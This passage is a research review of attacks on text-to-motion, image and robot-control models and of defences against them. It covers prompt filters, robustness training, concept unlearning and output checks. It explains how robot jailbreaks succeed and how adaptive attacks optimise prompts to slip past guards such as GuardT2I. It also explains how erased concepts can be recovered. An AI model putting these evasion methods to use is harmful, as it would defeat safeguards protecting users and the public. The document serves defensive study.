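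An attack could also affect robots more slowly, through the data used to train them. Uthana lets customers train robot-control systems on its generated motions, so a motion that doesn't match its prompt could be included if nobody checks it. A single clip would probably have little effect.

### What robot jailbreaks do and don't show

Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that RoboPAIR, an automated attack, got three LLM-controlled robotic systems to carry out harmful requests with a 100% success rate. In *JailWAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a robot-arm model behave unsafely in 84.2% of simulated tests, although human reviewers put only 22.2% of the tests in the most dangerous category.

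These success rates don't apply to text-to-motion models. RoboPAIR has to overcome refusals from the LLM that interprets commands for the robot, while MDM and MLD have no refusals. The model in *JailWAM* takes camera images and the robot's current state and directly produces arm movements, whereas a text-to-motion model produces human poses that need retargeting and a controller before a robot can perform them.

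Whether a command is safe depends on the robot's surroundings, whichever kind of model controls the robot. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* that "move forward" may be safe in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff. A text filter that judges a command by its wording alone can't tell these situations apart.

### Should researchers publish these attacks?

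Publishing an attack lets developers test a defence before someone else does. Alexander Robey, one of the researchers behind RoboPAIR, argues that developers need to know the strongest attacks to build strong defences. His team informed the robot manufacturers and leading AI companies before releasing its work. Motion research offers a small example, since *CSF* uses the published attacks to justify checking the output.

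A shared test can also show whether a defence makes a system less useful. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier robot studies for measuring how many attacks a defence stops without checking whether the robot still follows safe commands. It pairs each harmful goal with a harmless one in the same scene, so a robot that refuses everything would stop every attack but fail the harmless half of the test.

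The case against publication is that attackers can use the same code. Harmless examples give limited protection, because someone can replace the swimming clip with a harmful target and run the same search. Developers can't recall downloaded copies of open-weight models, so an attack may keep working on those copies after a fix. If a service has no filter or safety team, a published attack may help attackers before anyone is ready to respond.

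The case for publishing attacks currently seems stronger for motion models than for image services. ALERT-Motion gives an attacker little that a plain prompt or an uploaded animation wouldn't, and developers are still deciding what to check. On an image service, a tool that defeats a working filter can give immediate access to blocked content. Researchers can reduce that risk by warning the provider first and publishing success rates without the working prompts, but this makes the results harder for other teams to verify.

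## Can checking prompts or training for robustness stop these attacks?

Prompt checks can stop many odd-looking prompts and some disguised requests, but most checks have little to detect in a fluent sentence about an unrelated subject. Robustness training has made motion models far more reliable when users reword a description, but targeted attacks exploit a different weakness. The tests of prompt checks below all used image models, so the results may not apply to motion models.

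### Word lists

The simplest check rejects any prompt that contains a banned word. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) compared this check with an LLM judge and with their own check, which works on embeddings. They had an LLM write prompts around 578 banned concepts, then made two disguised versions of each prompt. One replaces the concept with a synonym, and the other with text optimised to have almost the same embedding. Half the prompts in each test set are safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

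| Check | Accuracy, concept named | Accuracy, synonym | Accuracy, optimised text | Upper bound on safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% | 39% |
| LLM judge | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% | 27% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 26% |

The last column follows from the accuracies but isn't in the paper. All three sets contain the same safe prompts, so a check blocks the same share of them, $f$, each time. If the check catches a share $c$ of the unsafe prompts, its accuracy is $a = (c + 1 - f)/2$. Since $c$ can't exceed 1, $f$ is at most $2(1-a)$, and the highest of the three accuracies gives the tightest bound.

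With 145 other concepts, the list's accuracy on synonyms was 48.2%, so it must have blocked a larger share of the safe prompts than of the unsafe ones. A word list catches little beyond plain requests. RIATIG can misspell a banned word, and ALERT-Motion's prompts rarely name the action. For motion, a list would also block harmless prompts, because "kick", "punch" and "shoot" are ordinary words in descriptions of sport.

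### A perplexity limit, worked through

A perplexity limit rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. It should work best against rule-based searches, which leave misspellings and stray names in prompts. In their survey of image attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that all but four of the attacks on safeguards produce ungrammatical prompts, and the four exceptions use an LLM.

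In ALERT-Motion's main test, the attack prompts found for MLD had an average perplexity of 113 for ALERT-Motion, 1,102 for RIATIG and 3,061 for macaronic prompting. The human-written descriptions averaged 391. A motion service that rejected prompts with a perplexity above 700 would block the average RIATIG and macaronic prompts but accept the average ALERT-Motion prompt. To block that prompt too, the service would have to lower its limit below 113, and it would then reject the average human-written description.

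We can't tell from these averages how many harmless prompts the limit of 700 would block. Perplexity is never negative, so an average of 391 means that at most $391/700$, or 56%, of the descriptions can exceed 700. The real share is probably much lower, but the service would need the individual values to find out.

The service could also reject text that is suspiciously fluent. A lower limit of 150 would stop the average ALERT-Motion prompt on MLD, but it would also penalise users who write full sentences. The attacker could evade the limit by adding one unusual word.

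For image models, the perplexity gap between prompts written by people and those written by LLMs is small. The fluent attack prompts in *Erased but Exploitable* had an average perplexity of 569 to 653, compared with 505 for prompts written by people. An attacker can also build the checks into the search, as *AutoPrompt* (2025) does by penalising both high perplexity and banned words.

### Looking for banned concepts in the embedding

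Latent Guard compares the embedding of a prompt with the embeddings of banned concepts, so it doesn't depend on exact wording. Comparing raw CLIP embeddings was only 50.4% accurate on the optimised text, because the other words in a prompt also affect its embedding. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues therefore trained a small layer on top of the frozen encoder.

If the banned concept were "boat", the training data might pair "a man paints a boat" with a safe counterpart, "a man paints a fence". Training moves the first sentence towards the concept and the second away from it. Without the safe counterparts, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scored as more suspicious than a random safe one fell from 91% to 61% for prompts that used synonyms of the banned concepts. Once trained, Latent Guard blocks any prompt that comes too close to a concept on the list. The operator can add concepts without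 retraining, and checking 578 of them takes about a millisecond. Accuracy was lower on prompts from other sources: 79% on one collection and 70% on another.

This check should catch mixed-language words and many RIATIG prompts, because those attacks work by moving the embedding towards the target. Whether it catches ALERT-Motion prompts depends on which part of the model fails. It can detect the aquarium sentence if CLIP places it close to "swim", but not if the embedding is accurate and the motion generator turns it into the wrong movement.

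The threshold is also a weak point. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) argues that an attacker can keep changing a prompt until its similarity to the banned concept falls just below the limit. The targeted problem sets the same kind of limit on text similarity. The optimised text in the Latent Guard tests was aimed at CLIP, not at Latent Guard itself, so the 82.9% does not measure how Latent Guard performs under adaptive attack.

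### Turning the embedding back into a sentence

In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to reconstruct a prompt from its embedding, using 10 million image captions and no attack prompts. The model reproduces an ordinary prompt almost unchanged. For example, it added "and roses" to the end of "A rose pattern with many different flowers", and the two sentences had a similarity of 0.98. It tends to turn an attack prompt into a description of what the prompt's embedding actually encodes.

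GuardT2I then checks the reconstruction for 25 banned words and compares it with the original prompt. The comparison alone ranked an attack prompt as more suspicious than a normal one about 95% of the time, versus 60% for the banned-word check.

Of the checks discussed here, GuardT2I best fits the targeted problem, because it tests whether the text and its embedding agree. If it decoded the sentence about cows drifting on the marina as "boats in a marina", it could flag the mismatch even if nobody had banned boats. However, it has the same weakness as Latent Guard. If it decoded the aquarium sentence as a sentence about an aquarium, the prompt would pass, whatever motion the generator then produced.

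The share of normal prompts that GuardT2I would block is uncertain. With its threshold set to reject 5% of normal prompts, 3% to 26% of attack prompts still succeeded, depending on the attack. When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold to catch 95% of attack prompts, GuardT2I wrongly flagged 0.35% to 42% of normal ones, with an average of 19%.

### LLM judges

An operator can also ask an LLM whether a prompt is safe. The judge in the Latent Guard comparison was a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. It did better on optimised text than on prompts that named the banned concept. Both tests used the same safe prompts, so the judge must have caught 24 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts when they contained optimised text, perhaps because strange text looks suspicious.

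A judge should therefore do well against RIATIG's misspellings and macaronic prompts. It could also recognise a paraphrase such as "as I bounce and bound" as a description of jumping. But it would have no good reason to block advice about observing other people's gestures, because that text is harmless and the error occurs in the motion model. A stronger LLM would have the same difficulty unless it could predict the motion model's errors.

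The judge took 0.383 seconds per prompt, several hundred times as long as Latent Guard. We can infer from its accuracies that it blocked at most 27% of safe prompts, but we can't determine the exact share.

### Newer checks and adaptive attacks

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also classifies embeddings, but uses only the embedding of the token that marks the end of the prompt, because it summarises the whole text. A small network, trained on about 16,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts, gives this embedding a safety score. If the score is too low, SafeGuider searches for words to delete until the remaining prompt is safe but still similar to the original, then generates an image from it instead of refusing.

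The table shows how several checks performed on two kinds of attack prompts and on ordinary captions from two datasets. The human-written prompts request sexual content without explicit words.

| Check | Human-written prompts missed | SneakyPrompt prompts missed | Ordinary captions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91% | 33% | 1% and 1% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 82% | 19% | 2% and 0.2% |
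| NSFW Text Classifier | 25% | 7% | 29% and 35% |
| GuardT2I | 25% | 7% | 73% and 48% |
| SafeGuider | 5% | 3% | 0.7% and 0.2% |

The commercial services rarely flag normal prompts but miss most of the subtle attack prompts. Their default settings may explain much of this. When Yang and colleagues adjusted the threshold of OpenAI's service to catch 95% of attack prompts, the service flagged 28% of normal prompts on average, not very far from GuardT2I's 19%.

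GuardT2I's miss rates are similar in the two papers, but its false-positive rate rises from 5% to at least 48%. A likely reason is that the ordinary prompts came from different collections. A motion service couldn't assume that a threshold chosen for image captions would suit motion prompts such as "a person walks forward".

SafeGuider has by far the best results in the table, but it may have learned differences in style as well as content, because its ordinary examples are image captions and its unsafe examples come from collections of attack prompts. Sensitivity to style could be useful for motion. A classifier trained on plain movement descriptions might flag ALERT-Motion's diary-like sentences, though it would also flag the legitimate scene texts that some developers want their models to accept.

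*DiSCO* (2026) also changes prompts instead of blocking them. It adds a suffix optimised to steer the output away from unsafe images, and it needs no access to the image model's internals. Across four models, four existing defences and four attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 32.9% to 18.8%, so more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded still did.

Fixed collections of old attack prompts are an easy test, because nobody wrote those prompts to beat the new check. Yang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack with full knowledge of GuardT2I. It minimised

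$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{guard}},$$

where the first loss is low when the prompt produces the forbidden content, the second is low when it gets past GuardT2I, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The two goals conflict. To pass, a prompt has to resemble its own reconstruction, but to work as a disguise, its embedding has to encode something else. As $\alpha$ rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the share of prompts that passed rose from 33% to 71%, while the share of those that produced the content fell from 36% to 13%. The best overall success rate was 16%, at $\alpha = 0.5$.

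Doubling the number of search steps raised the 16% figure to 24%, at about 30 minutes per prompt. The attack used gradients to choose tokens, so it doesn't show how well GuardT2I would work against an LLM that writes whole sentences. SafeGuider's low miss rates in the table were measured on existing collections of attack prompts, so they aren't comparable with these figures.

### How SATO makes motion models more stable

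A developer can retrain the model instead of checking prompts. SATO, the most thoroughly tested example for motion, uses reworded descriptions in training, like those in the synonym test described earlier. Chen and colleagues built the thesaurus from a random fifth of HumanML3D, with substitutes for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A program then replaced words in each description until it had changed words from two of these classes, and it altered 99% of the descriptions. For example, "A person walks forward on an angle to the right" became "A man walks ahead on an angle to the right". Some substitutes, such as "man" for "person", are not exact synonyms.

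SATO starts from a trained model such as T2M-GPT and keeps a frozen copy of it as a "teacher". It also unfreezes the CLIP text encoder, which most motion models leave unchanged. Training continues with the usual loss and three additional ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_2 + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_3 .$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ measures how far the new model's predictions on the original text are from the teacher's. Minimizing it preserves motion quality. $\mathcal{L}_3$ measures how far the new model's predictions on the reworded text are from its own predictions on the original text.

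$\mathcal{L}_2$ deals with attention, the weight that the text encoder gives to each word. If $\omega$ and $\tilde\omega$ are the attention weights before and after the rewording, and $T$ and $\tilde T$ are the positions of their $k$ largest values, then

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{2k}\Big(\sum_{i\in T}|\omega_i-\tilde\omega_i| + \sum_{i\in \tilde T}|\omega_i-\tilde\omega_i|\Big).$$

For a three-word text with $\omega = (0.1, 0.3, 0.7)$, $\tilde\omega = (0.5, 0.1, 0.2)$ and $k=2$, the two largest weights are on the second and third words before the rewording, and on the first and third words after it. The absolute changes in weight add up to $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$ for the first pair and $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$ for the second, so the loss is $1.6/4 = 0.4$. Chen and colleagues get 0.325 from the same numbers because they mistakenly take the first and second words as the top two after the rewording.

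The paper is also inconsistent about the weights. The main text gives $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, while the appendix reports the same best result with the values of $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ swapped.

### SATO's results

For the human ratings, 35 people judged 200 motions per model.

| Model | FID, original text | FID, reworded text | Rated accurate, original | Rated accurate, reworded |
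|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2M-GPT | 0.141 | 1.754 | 76.5% | 41.5% |
| T2M-GPT, extra data only | 0.233 | 0.395 | – | – |
| T2M-GPT with SATO | 0.157 | 0.155 | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| MoMask | 0.045 | 0.969 | 87.5% | 49.5% |
| MoMask with SATO | 0.065 | 0.070 | 89.0% | 81.5% |

SATO almost eliminates the drop in performance when prompts are reworded, but its FID on the original text is slightly worse. Training takes 12.6 hours, compared with 5.1 for the original T2M-GPT, but generating a motion takes no longer.

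Adding the reworded descriptions to the training data, without SATO's other changes, achieves about 85% of SATO's improvement on reworded text (see the row for extra data), but it harms results on the original text more than SATO does. The attention loss seems to account for much of the remaining improvement. FID on reworded text was 0.383 without the attention loss and 0.173 without $\mathcal{L}_3$.

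The test probably makes SATO look somewhat better than it is, because the same thesaurus supplied the substitutes for training and testing. A second test gives some reassurance. Chen and colleagues gave reworded descriptions from another dataset, KIT-ML, to a version of T2M-GPT trained on HumanML3D. People rated 85.0% of the motions accurate with SATO and 49.5% without it.

### Why stability may not stop a targeted attack

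SATO trains a model to give similar motions for similar prompts. A targeted attack needs a dissimilar prompt to produce a similar motion, and none of the three additional losses penalises that. For example, a model that generated a waving motion for every prompt would have an $\mathcal{L}_3$ of zero. Only the teacher and the usual training loss prevent this, and the teacher may already produce the target motion from the adversarial prompt.

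SATO might still help by accident. If an adversarial prompt works only with one exact wording, making the model treat it like similar prompts could remove the effect. But stability could also help the attacker, because reworded versions of a successful prompt would be more likely to work too, giving the attacker more variants to choose from. Chen and colleagues tested SATO only against rewording. Running ALERT-Motion and RIATIG on T2M-GPT and MoMask, with and without SATO, would show which effect is larger.

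LEAF, a related method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, trains CLIP's text encoder to resist character changes. During training, it looks for the single character change that moves a sentence's embedding furthest. It tries a space at 50 random positions, picks the position where the space moves the embedding most, and tries 50 random characters there. The encoder then learns to give the altered sentence the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one. When an attacker changed one character in a news classification task, LEAF raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3%.

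LEAF could make RIATIG's misspellings ineffective. If "cwos" had nearly the same embedding as "cows", the misspelling would no longer weaken the reference to cows. Borrowed words such as "marina" would still make the model draw boats. LEAF probably wouldn't affect ALERT-Motion, since its prompts don't rely on misspellings.

### More data and adversarial training

Miao and colleagues propose two defences for motion models, larger training sets and adversarial training, but they test neither.

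More training data would probably strengthen the link between words and movements, which is weak in models trained on small datasets. But it is unlikely to be enough by itself, because attackers can still steer image generators, which learn from vastly more examples. MDM and MLD also keep CLIP frozen, so training on more motions would not correct any errors in how CLIP encodes text.

Adversarial training means running the attack during training and teaching the model the correct response to each prompt the attack finds. LEAF does this for character changes, where the correct response is obvious because the meaning stays the same. The correct response to ALERT-Motion's prompts is much less clear. For example, no particular movement is correct for advice about observing gestures, so somebody would have to choose one, or the model would have to learn to refuse. Training the model to avoid the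 target motion could also be a mistake, because some of these prompts are reasonable paraphrases of the target description.

Adversarial training would also take a lot of computation. Each adversarial prompt takes 500 to 1,000 queries to find, so collecting 10,000 would require generating 5 to 10 million clips, and the attacker could then search again on the retrained model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided a similar problem by replacing a strong attack that took 118 seconds per batch with a simpler one that took about three seconds, and their encoder ended up almost as robust. A faster substitute for ALERT-Motion might make adversarial training practical for motion models, but it would have to find fluent prompts, which random character changes can't do.

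## Can a model be made unable to produce the harmful output?

A defence that changes the model or checks its output doesn't have to recognise the prompt as an attack. If a motion model can't produce a punch, RIATIG's misspellings and ALERT-Motion's fluent sentences should both fail, because no wording will produce one. None of the methods below has clearly achieved this. Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen kind of output, can make harmful motions less likely when a prompt asks for them openly. But tests on image models show that an attacker can often recover the erased ability.

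### Harmful motions in the training data

Motion models can produce violent movements because their training data contains them. De Matteis and colleagues counted a motion as harmful if any of its descriptions contained a word from a hand-made list. By this measure, 7.7% of HumanML3D and 14.9% of Motion-X, a larger dataset of about 81,000 clips, are harmful. Kicks make up 3.4% of HumanML3D and 4.9% of Motion-X, and weapons appear in up to 5% of Motion-X.

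A word count is a rough measure because it would include a soccer kick but miss a punch described as "a man pulls his arm back and then swings it forward". A picture can usually be recognized as harmful at a glance, but a punch has to be recognized from a sequence of poses that may each be harmless.

A model might therefore assemble a harmful motion from safe parts, even if its training data included no clips with harmful labels. There is some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues, who developed SafeMo, retrained a motion model called DiP without the clips that the word list caught. On harmful descriptions, its R-1 fell only from 31% to 25%, compared with 3% for guessing. Some of these matches may come from harmless parts of a description, such as walking forward before a kick. On Motion-X, the R-1 of a retrained MoMask fell further, from 29% to 12%.

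Retraining MoMask took De Matteis and colleagues about a day, and a developer would have to repeat it whenever the list changed. Most unlearning methods edit the finished model instead.

### Redirecting the text

UCE, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), edits the matrices that pass the text embedding to the image network. After the edit, the embedding $c_i$ of an unwanted concept gives the output that a harmless embedding $c_i^{*}$, such as that of an empty prompt, gave before. In the version used by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the new matrix $W$ minimises

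$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - W_{\text{old}}c_i^{*}\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2,$$

where $E$ contains the concepts to erase and $P$ the concepts to preserve. The $\lambda_2$ term keeps the whole matrix close to the old one. The problem has an exact solution,

$$W = W_{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{i\in E} c_i^{*}c_i^{\top} + \lambda_1\sum_{j\in P} c_jc_j^{\top} + \lambda_2 I\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E} c_ic_i^{\top} + \lambda_1\sum_{j\in P} c_jc_j^{\top} + \lambda_2 I\Big)^{-1},$$

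so the edit needs no training and takes about a second.

An example with one-dimensional embeddings shows why the erasure can be incomplete. Suppose the unwanted concept has the embedding 1, the empty prompt has the embedding 0, and the old weight is 1. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and no other concepts to preserve, the new weight is $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.09$. The concept's output falls from 1 to about 0.09, but an embedding of 11 would still produce an output of 1.

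RECE, the method of Gong and colleagues, looks for such leftover embeddings and erases them too. For an erased concept $c$, it calculates

$$c' = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i W_{i,\text{new}}^{\top}W_{i,\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_{i,\text{new}}^{\top}W_{i,\text{old}}\Big)c,$$

which is the embedding that best reproduces the old output in the edited model, with a penalty $\lambda$ on its length. It then applies UCE to $c'$ and repeats. Without the penalty, erasing $c'$ badly damaged pictures of unrelated subjects.

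Gong and colleagues tested how well UCE and RECE remove sexual content from Stable Diffusion. A black-box attack succeeded on 83% of prompts with the original model, 33% after UCE and 13% after RECE. Two attacks with access to the model's internals still succeeded about 80% of the time against UCE and 65% against RECE. Erasing many concepts can also make the pictures worse. Gandikota and colleagues could erase about 100 artists' styles before picture quality suffered, but at 500 the average score for how well pictures matched their text had fallen from 31.3 to 21.1.

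De Matteis and colleagues adapted both methods to MoMask and BAMM, which receive the text as a vector joined to the motion tokens. They edited the matrix that converts the CLIP embedding into this vector to redirect harmful descriptions to the empty prompt. The empty prompt generally worked better as a replacement than "walk" or "stand".

### Replacing motion codes

De Matteis and colleagues also proposed Latent Code Replacement (LCR), which leaves the text side alone and changes the codebook, where each entry, or code, stands for a short piece of movement. LCR looks for the codes most closely associated with harmful clips. For each code $k$, it calculates

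$$s_k = \frac{N_k(D_f)}{N_k(D_r)},$$

where $N_k(D_f)$ is the number of harmful motions that use the code and $N_k(D_r)$ is the number of safe ones. If one code occurs in 60 harmful and 300 safe motions, its score is 0.2. Another code in 90 harmful and 9,000 safe motions scores only 0.01, because it is probably part of ordinary movement.

LCR then overwrites the highest-scoring codes with a randomly chosen safe code, adding a little noise so that no two entries are identical. The model may still select the code for a kick, but the decoder now receives a different movement. The procedure takes about 15 seconds. In MoMask, replacing 4 codes left much of the harmful movement in place, and replacing 16 worked better.

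The method assumes that single codes represent recognisable actions. De Matteis and colleagues tested this by inserting codes into the token sequences of harmless motions. One code produced a high kick with the left leg and another a lower kick with the right. This supports the assumption for kicks, but a punch made up of codes that are common in safe motions would be harder to remove.

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) uses a related idea for images. It compares harmful prompts with safe counterparts to estimate which directions in the codebook carry harmful content, then removes those directions from the entries instead of replacing whole entries.

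### Subtracting a harmful version of the model

SafeMo, published in January 2026, works on DiP, a diffusion model without a codebook. Wang and colleagues first make the model worse on purpose by adding a small set of trainable weights (a LoRA adapter) and training them to reproduce harmful motions. The losses cover joint positions, velocities, accelerations, sliding feet and the match with the text. The training also includes harmful motions with their segments shuffled or time reversed. On safe prompts, another loss pushes the model away from its original behaviour.

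The result is a model that is good at harmful motions and bad at safe ones. SafeMo subtracts the change:

$$\theta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_0).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ is the harmful weights, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the subtraction. If training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, a strength of 1 sets it to 0.40. Reversing the change is meant to weaken harmful motions and preserve safe ones.

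The fixed version uses a strength of 1.0 for every prompt. In the gated version, an LLM judges whether each prompt seems unsafe, and the program uses a strength of 2.0 if it does and 0.05 if it doesn't. In the example, the weight would become 0.30 for an unsafe prompt and 0.495 for a safe one.

### How much do the models forget?

Both motion papers divide the data into a forget set, whose descriptions contain harmful words, and a retain set with everything else. The table shows their results on HumanML3D. On the retain set, lower FID and higher R-1 are better.

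| Model | Version | Forget FID | Forget R-1 | Retain FID | Retain R-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoMask | Original | 0.96 | 15.9% | 0.06 | 29.0% |
| | Retrained without harmful clips | 13.6 | 12.9% | 0.09 | 29.1% |
| | UCE | 25.0 | 10.5% | 0.40 | 25.7% |
| | RECE | 58.5 | 6.9% | 12.6 | 12.1% |
| | LCR | 12.4 | 13.3% | 0.08 | 28.7% |
| DiP | Original | 0.44 | 30.8% | 0.25 | 48.2% |
| | Retrained without harmful clips | 3.0 | 24.9% | 0.30 | 47.6% |
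| | SafeMo, fixed | 10.3 | 16.8% | 2.22 | 33.5% |
| | SafeMo, gated | 31.1 | 8.6% | 0.41 | 38.6% |

The papers use different standards for forget FID. De Matteis and colleagues want it to match that of a model trained without the harmful clips. For MoMask, that target is 13.6, and LCR comes close at 12.4. Wang and colleagues count a higher value as better. By their standard, RECE beats SafeMo, although RECE also ruins the safe motions. By the first standard, both versions of SafeMo score too high, because DiP retrained without the harmful clips has a forget FID of only 3.0.

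Overshooting need not be a problem for safety, since a figure standing still is a safe response to a request for a punch. But a high FID shows only that the motions look unlike real harmful ones, so a broken model would score high too. When Wang and colleagues removed SafeMo's main loss for learning harmful motions, the gated version's forget FID rose from 28 to 47. Learning less about harmful motions seems unlikely to help a model forget them. The variety of the gated version's motions also fell by nearly half, so the higher FID may largely reflect damage.

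The headline comparison with LCR isn't like for like either. Wang and colleagues report a forget FID 2.5 times as high as LCR's on HumanML3D, but they compared SafeMo on DiP with LCR's result on MoMask, which they took from the earlier paper. They also report that the gated version's retain R-1 is 34.5% higher than LCR's, but DiP had a much higher R-1 to begin with. Relative to the original models, gated SafeMo loses about a fifth of its R-1 on safe prompts, while LCR loses about 1%.

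On Motion-X, Wang and colleagues report that SafeMo's forget FID is 14.4 times as high as LCR's. That ratio reflects LCR's failure there as much as SafeMo's effect. LCR changed MoMask's forget FID only from 2.03 to 2.22 and its R-1 from 28.9% to 28.3%, so the model apparently still produced most of the harmful motions. Replacing a few codes may not be enough for Motion-X's wider range of harmful actions. UCE and RECE lowered the forget R-1 to about 3%, but they also lowered R-1 on safe prompts from 34% to below 5%. Wang and colleagues give no Motion-X results for the original DiP, so it isn't clear how much SafeMo changed it.

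A survey of 50 people provides some evidence that SafeMo works. Of the participants, 98% agreed that the gated version had removed the unsafe part of the motions they saw, and 86% agreed for the fixed version. The survey used only three prompts for each version, which is too few to measure how often the method fails.

### What happens with an innocent-looking prompt?

UCE and RECE act on the text embedding, so, like Latent Guard, they will probably miss a disguised prompt if the mistake happens later, in the motion generator.

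LCR looks more promising because it acts after the model has interpreted the prompt. In the one example De Matteis and colleagues show, with the prompt "a man swings his right leg back and forth", the model still generates a kick with UCE but not with LCR. They don't report a success rate over many such prompts, and this one describes the kick fairly openly. An attacker's search might also find a prompt that builds the target motion from codes LCR left unchanged. The attacker wouldn't need to know which codes are missing, because the search scores finished clips.

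Gated SafeMo depends on its prompt classifier. A disguised prompt that passes as safe gets a subtraction strength of 0.05, one fortieth of the strength for unsafe prompts. That is close to no subtraction, and with a strength of zero, the forget FID in Wang and colleagues' ablation was 1.7, compared with 28 for the gated version. The classifier tends to be too strict and has flagged prompts about golf and dancing, so it would catch some disguised prompts by accident. But it would probably miss the aquarium sentence, as other prompt filters would, so the gate brings back a weakness that unlearning could have avoided.

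The fixed version doesn't have this weakness, but it makes the output worse for every user. On safe prompts, FID rises from 0.25 to 2.22 and R-1 falls from 48% to 34%. Wang and colleagues also observed more sliding feet and smaller, more cautious movements. The fixed version worked about as well on harmful prompts not used in training, but the text of those prompts was recognisably harmful. It is uncertain whether the subtraction would also weaken a punch generated from an unrelated sentence.

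Neither paper reports an adaptive attack, such as running ALERT-Motion, RIATIG or a similar search on the models after unlearning. The forget-set results therefore show how the models respond to ordinary harmful requests, not how well they resist someone trying to get around the defence.

### Can erased concepts come back?

Image researchers have tested this more thoroughly. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between a model that avoids a concept and one that has lost the ability to draw it. The first kind may avoid drawing a dog when the prompt contains "dog" but still draw one when guided some other way. They erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion and tried several ways of bringing them back. Like SafeMo, the task-vector method they tested trains the model towards the concept and then subtracts the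 resulting change. The percentages show how often a classifier found the concept in the picture.

| Test | UCE | RECE | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt for the concept | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Adversarial prompt | 27% | 7% | 10% |
| Optimised text embedding | 71% | 58% | 6% |
| Extra noise during generation | 22% | 13% | 11% |
| Picture started by the original model | 62% | 45% | 6% |
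| Unrelated concepts (higher is better) | 75% | 72% | 60% |

UCE and RECE seem mostly to teach the model to avoid the target concept. The task vector removes more of the concept but also does more damage to unrelated ones, which is consistent with the loss of quality in fixed SafeMo. The prompt row is the closest to a black-box attack, because an attacker who can only type prompts can't enter an optimised embedding or a half-finished picture. However, the attack in that row also used the model's internals.

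Even the task vector worked poorly when the model was given part of a picture. With part of *Starry Night* hidden, the model could fill in a recognisable version of the missing area. This could matter for motion, because DiP continues from a short stretch of earlier movement. If a service let users supply the start of a punch, DiP might finish it, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

Sometimes an attacker needs no search. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) points out that a prompt may look safe in one test but produce the erased concept from different random noise. Anyone who can rerun the prompt can exploit this, and a test with one output per prompt will miss it.

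Fixed lists of test prompts can also make erasure look more robust than it is. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents propose a test, criticise it, run it and use the result to plan the next one. Their system found 4.3% more failures than the strongest of five other LLM-based methods.

Erasure works better for some concepts than for others. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) added small patterns of internal activity from the original model to the edited one. This often restored objects and sexual content, but had little effect on most art styles and copyrighted subjects. For example, after UCE had erased bicycles, adding the original model's patterns made every test picture score as containing one, while random patterns had no effect. Because the added patterns carry information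 from the original model, they may supply some of the missing concept rather than reveal that the edited model had kept it.

Publishing the weights gives an attacker further options. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that further training can reverse unlearning methods based on fine-tuning. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, identified erased concepts within seconds by comparing the original and edited weights, so an attacker may not need to be told what the developer erased. Anyone who has the original weights can use those instead, so unlearning protects a hosted service much better than an edited copy of a public model.

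Newer methods resist attacks better, usually with some trade-off. *TEA* (2026), which edits only the text encoder, compares erasure methods on three attacks. Five methods, including TEA, kept the average attack success rate below 5%. The rate was above 30% for every method with better image quality than TEA, as measured by FID.

### Checking the output

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and inspect its output. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, for example, returns a black image if it detects unsafe content. Users can switch it off on a local copy, but not on a hosted service.

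*DTVI* (2026) combines a check on the text with suppression during image generation, because some harmful meaning can get through the text stage and appear in the image. For video, *TrajShield* (2026) argues that running the generator to inspect its output takes too much computation, so it predicts from the prompt how the scene will develop. However, a prediction based on the text could miss harmful output caused by the generator's mistake. Motion clips take much less computation to generate than video, so a motion service could check the finished clip.

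One simple design could use an encoder such as TMR to compare each clip with recordings of forbidden gestures. A targeted attack succeeds by making the output as close as possible to a particular motion, and the closer it gets, the easier the clip should be to recognise. An attacker facing a prompt filter, by contrast, can move the text far from the target and still succeed.

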